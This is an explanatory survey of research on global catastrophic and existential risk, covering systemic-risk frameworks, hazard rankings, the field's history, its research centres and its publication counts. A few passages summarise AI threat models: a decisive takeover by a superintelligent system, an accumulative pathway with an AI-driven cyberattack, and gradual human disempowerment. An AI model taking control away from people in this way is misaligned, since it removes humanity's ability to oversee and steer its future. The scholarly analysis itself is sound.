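Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, join two bodies of research that have had little contact. Research on systemic risk examines how trouble spreads through connected systems such as banks and supply chains, but mostly considers disasters that civilisation would survive. Research on extinction and collapse often studies one cause at a time. They ask how the global system could produce a catastrophe that kills, as a rough guide, at least 10% of humanity. They avoid the term "existential risk" because applying it requires judging which other outcomes are as bad as extinction.

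Their framework has four parts: hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. They argue that much of each arises inside the global system, meaning the worldwide network of economic, political and cultural relations. Nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI come from within it, unlike asteroids. People create these hazards because they gain power or profit while everybody shares the danger. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 companies and state producers account for over 70% of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted.

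Three trends have probably made the system more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity, and greater dependence on technology that no single person fully understands. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the first with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Suppose 100 untied ladders each have a 1% chance of falling independently. On average one will fall, and the chance that all 100 fall is effectively zero. If tying them together leaves a 0.1% chance that they all fall together, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder, but losing them all becomes a real possibility. Tying them therefore looks safer to anyone who considers only average losses. World trade may work similarly, since imports make up for one country's bad harvest, but a large enough failure can spread to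 every country.

Amplification occurs when a shock causes much more damage than its direct impact. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the disruption cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Human reactions can also amplify a shock. If food prices jump and governments restrict exports to protect their own people, prices usually rise further.

A latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. A geoengineering scheme that held down temperatures would create one, because the planet would warm very quickly if war or societal collapse ended the scheme. Other latent risks would appear only after a collapse. Survivors might live in small, scattered groups, and a group might need many more people to cooperate effectively than to avoid inbreeding. Groups too small to cooperate effectively could dwindle until nobody was left, even if the planet were still habitable.

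Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that describing a whole system can obscure which people and organisations are responsible. They also doubt that the usual view of risk, as a hazard that occurs with some probability, works for causes that develop slowly and trigger each other.

### Ten hazards out of 302

Most of the hazards that governments and disaster agencies list could never threaten the whole world. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council had described 302 hazards, including floods, invasive species and cyberattacks. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the few that could lead to a global or existential catastrophe. They reviewed the literature, consulted experts and used 254 responses to a survey of specialists.

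They ranked the hazards by agreement. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people saying yes and 39 saying no. Hazards with fewer than five responses were left out. The ten that scored highest were:

- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
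- **Technological:** nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- **Social:** international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the original 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards.

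The ranking measures how many experts think escalation is possible, not how likely or severe it would be. If five experts had assessed a hazard and all said it could escalate, it would have ranked equal with war. This may be why algal blooms, which can poison seafood and kill fish, are on the same list as nuclear winter.

The findings on governance depend less on the exact ranking. Stauffer and colleagues identified ten features that these hazards tend to share, and matched each with a weakness in the way institutions manage risk and a past disaster that showed it:

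| Feature of the hazard | Weakness in governance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially | Poor preparation | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 |
| Reaches the whole world | Authority stops at borders | COVID-19 |
| Sets off further failures | Poor coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Changes society irreversibly | Rigid institutions | Financial crisis, 2007–08 |
| Exceeds the capacity to respond | Overwhelmed services | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
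| Erodes trust | Fragile cooperation | The Cold War |
| Is complex and uncertain | Poor handling of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Needs several governments to act | Unclear responsibility | Migration to Europe, 2015–16 |
| Often comes from technology | Rules lag behind invention | Bird flu experiments, 2011 |
| Is new | Failure to anticipate | Chernobyl, 1986 |

They conclude that current institutions suit events of known frequency and manageable severity but are not fit to deal with the worst cases. For example, the chance of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more, large enough to cool the planet, is about one in six per century, yet no global fund is dedicated to preparing for one.

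Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that none of the disasters in the table was a global catastrophe. The disasters are reasonable evidence that institutions respond badly under pressure, but weaker evidence about irreversible change. The financial crisis, for example, did lasting damage, but economies grew again afterwards.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the systemic view to AI. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her accumulative pathway has five steps:

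1. Many different AI systems cause local harms, such as false news stories, cyberattacks and job losses.
2. The harms spread through the parts of society connected to each system. They do not reach everywhere at once.
3. Harms from different sources meet and make each other worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one system to another.

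Her example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, and surveillance has made people distrust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

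Accumulating harms alone are not enough to cause a collapse, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. In the model, damage to society ranges from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no capacity for repair is left. If harms add 2 points a year and people repair 10% of the existing damage each year, the damage stops growing at 20, however long the harms continue.

Now suppose that damage also weakens the ability to repair. If D is the current damage, let people repair 0.1 × D × (1 − D/100) points a year:

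| Harm added each year | Damage settles at | Damage runs away above | Shock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 1.6 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 2.1 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 2.4 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

As the yearly harm rises, a smaller shock is enough to start a collapse. Above 2.5 points a year, damage grows without any shock, because that is the most people can repair in a year. This fits Kasirzadeh's account of a society that looks stable until a modest event brings it down. Even after crossing the threshold, society in the model slowly repairs itself if people stop the new harms before the damage reaches 100.

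Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the world is now far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that the harm would be permanent, and most of those economies later recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a strength, because it reflects how the world works and helps regulators identify what to monitor. She proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. But she leaves the critical thresholds for later research, and regulators could not act on them until someone works them out.

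### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends with society breaking down, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that could happen while the economy was booming and every AI system was doing roughly what its owner wanted. Humanity would end up permanently unable to influence its own future, which is the third of the losses that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish.

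The argument starts from why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because they are needed, since firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

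If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people would no longer be needed in the same way. They would also lose much of their deliberate influence, since people without jobs cannot put pressure on employers by striking. Competition would drive the change, because firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

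"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which could eventually lead to extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative case an enormous loss of human potential. Under the expected-value definition, whether that case is an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future without human control would be.

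The argument for expecting the loss to be permanent is that cruel regimes and destructive ideologies have always depended on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs tended to collapse. A system that ran without people could ignore those needs and carry on, so past recoveries might be a poor guide.

The argument is weaker on how humanity would reach that point. People would have votes, property and armies for much of the transition, and could use them to tax AI profits or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such efforts would be hard to sustain, because the companies profiting from AI would work to undo them. But voters can also influence companies, and those who have lost their jobs have a strong motive to demand new laws.

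*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, questions their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans lose their influence. The assumption is harder to defend for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because AI development depends on the same power grids and markets that are failing. A breakdown might stop the source of the harm before the damage became permanent. The assumption is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an economy that keeps growing.

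### Whether a wider category can still set priorities

Those who want to widen the study of existential risk say that the narrow version is misleading. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that listing "existential risks" confuses hazards with risks, and so leaves out half of what determines whether people survive. Kasirzadeh adds that when one group of experts handles social harms from AI and another handles existential risks, nobody is responsible for the ways social harms could lead to existential risks. Cremer and Kemp want the field to adopt more varied definitions and methods.

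This broader approach risks making almost everything relevant. The vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list include the collapse of empty space, greeting customs that spread disease, and social norms that favour large families. Someone with a limited budget cannot tell from such a list what to do first. Ord deliberately kept his concept narrower, and Kasirzadeh quotes him as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Stauffer and colleagues also recommend a narrow focus, on the few hazards that could become catastrophic.

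Separating the outcome from the routes to it resolves much of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues add routes but keep Bostrom's outcome, so their approach need not dilute the category. A slow harm belongs in the category to the extent that it makes permanent loss more likely, and the formula for risk factors puts it on the same scale as an asteroid impact. In the earlier example, halving the chance of a great-power war would reduce existential risk by 0.75 percentage points. If halving false news reduced it by 0.001 points, reducing the chance of war should take priority, however much harm false news does in other ways.

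Hardly anyone has made such estimates for slow harms, so the wider view, though probably more accurate as a description, is for now less useful for setting priorities. The narrow view's estimates can mislead too, because an estimate for engineered pandemics depends on how well governments will be working when one begins.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem by including an outcome that many people might not recognise as a catastrophe, in which humanity is rich and comfortable but has no say in its future. Better estimates would not settle whether humanity had then lost most of what mattered.

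### Evidence that harm has become irreversible

If societies took longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size, that would be a useful sign that accumulated harms can become permanent, because it would suggest that damage is weakening repair. Worsening conditions alone would not be enough to show this, since in the simple model damage also sometimes grows for a while and then stops growing. Researchers have looked for such warning signs in other complex systems, but Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these signs have so far been more useful for explaining past changes than for predicting new ones.

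Stronger evidence of irreversibility would come from cases where the damage remained after people removed its cause. If public trust stayed low for decades after a government banned a manipulative technology, the harm might be irreversible, although other causes could also keep trust low. A recovery within a few years would show that the harm was reversible. Researchers could also check whether people can still use older alternatives. For example, a hospital may be unable to return to paper records during a cyberattack if its staff have never used them.

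For gradual disempowerment, the important question is whether people can take back decisions they have handed to machines. Firms and governments sometimes try, and it would help to know how often they succeed and what they lose by doing so. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' claim about taxes. The claim would gain support if these states respond less to their citizens than similar states that depend on income tax. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so they could show only part of what might happen if a state needed nobody.

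Observations alone cannot prove that a loss will be permanent. Anyone arguing that it will be also needs to identify a mechanism that would keep blocking recovery, such as a state that no longer depends on its people, and give some reason to think that later generations could not remove that mechanism.

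## How scattered concern became a field of study

People have told stories about the end of the world for thousands of years. One of the oldest surviving stories, from Mesopotamia, describes a flood that drowned all but a few people. In such stories humanity nearly always continues, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in a new cycle of the universe. The idea that humanity could die out for natural reasons is only about two centuries old. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the start of the field that studies this and similar dangers to 2002.

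### Why extinction was hard to imagine

Many earlier thinkers believed that the universe could not permanently lose anything of value. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, based on an interview with a historian of the subject, gives several examples. Aristotle thought that people had probably developed each art and science as far as it could go, and then lost it, infinitely many times. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. If lost knowledge always returns and many other worlds are inhabited, the end of humanity would remove little of value from the universe.

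Belief in an apocalypse did not prepare people for the idea of human extinction either. A Last Judgement happens for a reason and usually leads to another life, but extinction could be an accident with nothing after it.

Medieval scholars took fossils for "jokes of nature", minerals that happened to imitate animals, so they did not see them as evidence that whole species can disappear. Later naturalists recognised fossils as the remains of living things. John Ray noticed that many matched no known species, but he supposed that those species still lived in unexplored parts of the world. Most scientists accepted extinction only after the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. People could still think of humanity as separate from nature until Charles Darwin's work made that difficult.

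Scientists also knew of nothing that could kill everyone soon. From the 1850s, the second law of thermodynamics implied that the Sun and the Earth would eventually grow cold, but Beard and Torres find no agreement on any quicker cause of extinction until the second half of the twentieth century. When the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" in 1874, he was thinking of everyone refusing to have children.

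Novelists and poets were less cautious. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man in 1805, and Mary Shelley published another in 1826, in which a plague kills nearly everyone. Her friend Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

### Scientists who organised around single threats

The first lasting organisations grew out of the atomic bomb. Scientists in Chicago who had worked on it founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the first issue appeared four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the bomb project's scientists, drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved the hands closer after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *A Brief History of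 Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) gives the new time as three minutes, while Beard and Torres give it as five. The Clock reached two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs, and moved back to seventeen in 1991. It has always expressed a judgement rather than a measurement, and was meant to persuade the public that they could still prevent a disaster.

Other scientists tried to influence governments more directly. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mainly through the slow effects of radioactive fallout. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. According to Beard and Bronson, the conferences did important groundwork for the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, the 1968 treaty on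 the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 treaty on biological weapons.

Concern about the environment developed separately. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group that included scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a model of the world that linked population, industry, pollution, food and resources. The book concluded that if current trends in these continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. It treated them as a connected system, decades before researchers on existential risk took up that approach.

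In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by filling the upper atmosphere with dust. This encouraged research on whether smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could have a similar effect. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their model of this "nuclear winter" in *Science* in 1983. Sagan wanted the findings to reach politicians and the public, so he wrote about them first in *Parade*, a popular magazine, where he said that human extinction was a real possibility. Under later estimates, billions of people would survive, but the warning apparently had political influence. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

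Beard and Torres find two weaknesses in this tradition. Its scientists usually followed one chain of causes, such as war leading to fire, smoke and famine, so they had little to say about what different dangers had in common. They also tended to oppose measures that would make a disaster less deadly, such as civil defence. They had good reason to fear that such measures might not work, and that governments would take greater risks if they trusted the measures. But their opposition left hardly anyone studying how people might survive if prevention failed.

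### Putting the threats together

The writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov surveyed many possible catastrophes in a popular book in 1979. The philosopher John Leslie went further in *The End of the World* (1996) by treating the total risk of extinction as a quantity to reason about directly. In the book's best-known argument, the doomsday argument, he asks readers to think of themselves as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live.

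Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far. Compare a short future, in which the final total is 200 billion, with a long one, in which it is 100 trillion. If you are a random sample, your chance of being the 100-billionth person is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 100 trillion in the second. Your position is therefore 500 times as likely if the future is short:

new odds of a short future = old odds × 500

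Someone who began by thinking the long future 100 times as likely as the short one should end up thinking the short one five times as likely as the long one. The result does not depend on what might kill everyone, so it applies to all the threats at once.

Beard and Torres report that researchers in the field widely accept arguments of this kind, while outsiders are generally sceptical. The scepticism is understandable, because when only a million people had been born, the same reasoning would have favoured a final total of two million over one of 200 billion by 100,000 to 1. Defenders can reply that very few people would be misled so badly, as a share of everyone who ever lives, but this assumes that a person may reason as a random sample of that group, which is the point in dispute.

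Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote for a much wider audience. *Our Final Century* (2003) covered nuclear war, biological weapons, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and physics experiments. He gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but credit the book with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

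Asimov and Leslie had already collected ways in which humanity or civilisation might end when Bostrom published his paper in 2002. Bostrom's paper was new in defining the subject by what humanity would lose, so that dangers studied by different specialists became versions of the same problem. This is a good reason to date the field to his paper, if one accepts his grouping.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves", without claiming that each wave replaced the last or that its members formed a single school.

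| Wave | What counts as existential risk | What it values | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from about 2002 | A threat to humanity's potential, including its potential to become posthuman | As many good lives as possible, greatly improved by technology | Tracing each threat from its cause; reasoning from humanity's place in history |
| Effective altruist and longtermist, after 2009 | The loss of a large fraction of expected value | Doing the most good, with future people counting as much as present ones | Expected value; subjective probabilities; surveys of experts |
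| Systemic and pluralist, from the 2010s | Often simply extinction, collapse or global catastrophe | No single ethical theory; often the harm to living people | Studying connected systems, vulnerability and exposure with many disciplines |

The first wave began with people who expected enormous benefits from technology but saw that the inventions they hoped for, such as gene editing and machines more intelligent than people, could be extremely dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom and other transhumanists could not easily accept this, because it would have meant giving up the future they wanted. They looked instead for ways to develop the technologies safely, which required studying the risks.

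The second wave brought in people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement concentrated at first on global poverty, but some members reasoned that most of the people they could help had not been born yet. They compared causes by how important, tractable and neglected they were, so the largest danger was not necessarily the best one to work on. Many members chose AI safety because they thought that few people were working on it and that more work could make a difference. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued for broad improvements, such as better education and political systems, in addition to measures against particular threats.

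Researchers in the third wave doubt that one can study the threats separately. In an early example, a 2014 paper, Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, limits beyond which environmental damage becomes dangerous. They asked how likely humanity was to cross a threshold from which it could not return.

The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann argues more sharply that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which are sudden, belong clearly to one discipline and come from impressive technology. In her view, they neglect "unsexy" risks such as soil erosion, freshwater shortages and overpopulation, which develop slowly and come from ordinary behaviour. Her choice of risks also reflects different values, because she is concerned with what living people would suffer in a catastrophe rather than with the future it would prevent.

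The boundaries between the waves are loose, so the scheme works better as a guide to three sets of assumptions than as a sequence of periods. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, summarise the same history but put Bostrom's work in the second wave, apparently because they count the earlier scientists as the first. Beard and Torres discuss Bostrom's later work on civilisation's vulnerabilities under the third wave, along with the three layers of defence proposed by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Rees, one of the earlier concerned scientists, co-wrote the classification by Avin and colleagues that Beard and Torres use as a leading example of the third wave.

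Beard and Torres also took part in the disputes they describe. They place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm", although they say that both this approach and longtermism offer valuable insights. Torres had criticised Bostrom's definition and in 2021 published an essay called "Against Longtermism". The chapter credits Torres as the first in the field to propose systematic study of the people who might destroy the world if they could. None of this makes the history wrong, but "techno-utopian", a term Cremer and Kemp also use, is a critic's name for the first wave, and Bostrom might well describe his reasons differently.

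### The rise and fall of research centres

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its research also covered forecasting, the ethics of human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. According to its closing statement, FHI had growing administrative difficulties with the faculty, which stopped the institute from raising money or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

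Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, blamed its closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in his final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. He also suggested that the institute was partly responsible. In remarks quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, he compared it to a fish that had grown too big for its hole, and said that a growing organisation must also adjust its relations with its surroundings.

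The university's statement called the closure a difficult decision and the institute's contribution important. Most of the detailed explanation therefore comes from the institute's side, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. His account still shows that a centre needed more than money. FHI had attracted wealthy donors, including Elon Musk according to the Oxford Times, but they could do little to help while the faculty forbade fundraising.

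Some of FHI's work continued elsewhere. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began within FHI and became independent. By then several other organisations had joined the field. Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge around the same time. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on catastrophic risks, followed in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

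Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a more recent organisation, brings Latin American perspectives to the subject. In May 2025 Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre, knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focused on existential or global catastrophic risk.

Much of the money behind this growth came from effective altruists. Beard and Torres consider this funding perhaps the movement's most important contribution to the field. It supported FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI, and helped to start the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also went to established policy organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

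A field that depends heavily on donors with similar views may find it hard to criticise them. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have kept their objections to themselves for fear of losing support. They give no evidence of how often this happened and no figure for the movement's share of the field's income. The field does have other sources of money. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for their chapter, and the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani.

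### More papers on dung beetles

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. In August 2012 he supported the point by counting papers in Scopus, a database of academic publications. He compared human extinction with several other subjects, including snowboarding, and found far fewer papers on it than on dung beetles. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* replied that somebody will devote a career to almost any subject. This is true, but it does not explain why so few people had devoted theirs to human extinction.

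A forum post from 2019, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, repeated the comparison with Google Scholar, using results since the start of 2018:

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| The same, or "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same, or any of several natural threats | 1,180 |

The totals depend on small choices about what to count. Excluding entries that were only citations reduced the number of dung beetle papers to 1,080 but hardly changed the total from the longest search for risks, which was then higher. But a sample showed that many of the papers in the risk total had nothing to do with threats to humanity, while the beetle papers were on topic. The post concludes that there was still more research on dung beetles. It adds that such counts leave out work by governments, which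 probably spend much more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles.

A more serious problem is that an expert can study a threat without using any of these words. A paper on smoke in the stratosphere or the orbit of an asteroid may be very useful for estimating the risk of extinction without mentioning it. Bostrom concedes in a note that much academic work bears on individual existential risks, and that only studies of existential risk or human extinction as such are rare. His counts therefore support a narrower complaint than the joke about beetles suggests. Scholars had studied the threats, but very few had compared them or asked what they had in common.

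### What newer counts show

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database with a much larger collection of publications, in July 2024. They found 3,437 documents that contained "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared source counts for less if many other documents cite it, because it is then weaker evidence that the two belong together. For example, if two papers share one source that 100 documents cite and another that only two cite, the strength of their link is 1/100 + 1/2 = 0.51, nearly all of it from the less-cited source.

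The grouping also helped remove irrelevant results. "Existential risk" can mean a danger to a company or a patient, and documents that use it this way tend to cite different literature. Jehn and colleagues read the titles and abstracts in each cluster and dropped eight clusters that most of them judged irrelevant. They later dropped three small ones that contained very little of use.

Ten clusters remained. One contains the field's founding texts, and five others cover AI, climate change, pandemics, emerging biotechnology, and food security and resilience. The remaining four cover governance, transhumanism, risk management, and reasoning about risk.

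The number of documents grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling about every three years and four months. These totals include some irrelevant documents, but another collection, in which researchers marked each relevant paper by hand, shows the same trend. Output fell in 2020 despite growing interest in disasters. Only the pandemic cluster grew that year, so Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers put their other work aside to study COVID-19.

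Part of the long-term growth must come from wider use of the terms. "Global catastrophic risk" became common only after 2008. A specialist in nuclear winter who started using either term would be counted without having changed subject. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger than the literature that uses the terms, and note that many other fields mention existential risk only as a point for discussion. Food security is an exception, because the founding texts directly inspired that cluster, which began in 2015.

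Sundaram and Mani found much smaller totals up to 2024:

| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 455 | 131 |
| Web of Science | 244 | 76 |

The OpenAlex results probably differ partly because Jehn and colleagues searched the full text where OpenAlex had it, as well as titles and abstracts, and so also caught passing mentions. None of the three searches covers the whole field. Sundaram and Mani point out that much of its work appears in reports, on internet forums or even in shared documents that never reach a journal.

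The old complaint that research on existential risk is scant therefore no longer holds for general work on the subject, though 150 documents a year is still few for a field that is supposed to cover every threat to humanity's future. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles, that the field has far more men than women, and that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain.

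In the Scopus results, these two countries account for 64.8% of the publications and other European countries for 38.8%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in several countries counts for each. South America has 3.4%, southern and south-eastern Asia 3.6%, and Africa 1.1%. Language alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, although searches in English will miss some work from these regions.

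The field still lacks some of the usual institutions of an academic discipline. Sundaram and Mani know of few journals, if any, that specialise in it. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences, and possibly new journals, to bring its scattered research together.

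## Why the field was slow to organise

The paper that Beard and Torres treat as the start of the field appeared 57 years after the first atomic bomb exploded. Even in 2010, only about ten new documents used the field's main terms. In 2013, Bostrom gave many reasons for this neglect. The subject crosses many disciplines and resists their usual methods, and research money may go to easier topics. People reason poorly about very large disasters. Many remedies need cooperation between states, but each country would rather let others pay for prevention. Few institutions are competent enough to act before any harm has occurred, and politicians can exploit threats that nobody can measure.

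Despite these obstacles, people have organised against some global threats. Astronomers have found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids, governments have set up an international panel on climate change, and nuclear powers have signed treaties to limit their weapons. An explanation of the field's slow start has to be consistent with these three cases.

### How the asteroid surveys began

As late as the 1980s, many scientists doubted that global catastrophes had ever happened. According to Beard and Torres, the prevailing view was that mass extinctions appeared in the fossil record only because the record was incomplete. In 1980, the Alvarez theory that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs challenged this view, but most scientists accepted it only after 1990, when researchers identified the Chicxulub crater in Mexico as the impact site.

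The US Congress ordered a study of the danger in the same year. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, an analysis by a group that promotes space exploration, matches such decisions with events in the sky. An asteroid had passed close to the Earth in 1989. In July 1994 a comet hit Jupiter, and Congress asked for a survey of all near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across. *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) describes another scare in March 1998, when astronomers learned that an asteroid almost that large might hit the Earth in 2028. Later observations ruled out an impact that year.

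In 1998 NASA took on the goal of finding 90% of these large objects within ten years. It reached the goal slightly late, at the end of 2010, according to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history of the project. By then it had found most of the asteroids that could threaten civilisation.

The next stage went much worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An impact by one of these could devastate a region. But the administration requested no new money and Congress provided none, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, by the NASA Office of Inspector General, puts the annual budget at $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, when NASA had found only about 10%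 of the objects. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) gives 40% for January 2019. By April 2025 the figure was about 45%, according to the Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA estimates the total from a sample of the sky, so changes in that estimate may explain some of the rise.

Astronomers have catalogued 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes (Todd, 2026, *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*). NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find the missing larger ones. Its expected cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Launch is planned for September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. The telescope should then take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% goal, 17 to 19 years after the deadline.

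The Planetary Society concludes that outside events drive policy, that decisions within NASA drive funding, and that much depends on individual initiative. Its evidence that events drive policy is a short list of events, which may omit alarms that led to no new policy. The list does include one event with no new policy listed beside it, the return of a large comet in 1992.

### Two other threats with organised responses

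The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, which published its first assessment in 1990. By then, scientists had been measuring rising carbon dioxide in the air for thirty years. Nuclear arms control began earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that summer.

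| | Asteroids | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had seen | A comet hitting Jupiter | Rising carbon dioxide | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and several crises |
| Who had to act | One state with a space industry | Most large economies | The states with the weapons |
| Who already had the expertise | Astronomers | Meteorologists and oceanographers | Physicists and military planners |
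| What remains undone | Over half of the 140-metre objects | Emissions are far higher than in 1990 | About 12,500 warheads in 2023 |

People can organise the study of a threat without organising protection against it. The IPCC has been very successful at gathering knowledge, but emissions have kept rising. Some proposed explanations fit a failure to study a threat much better than a failure to protect against it, or vice versa.

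### New threats and a new concept

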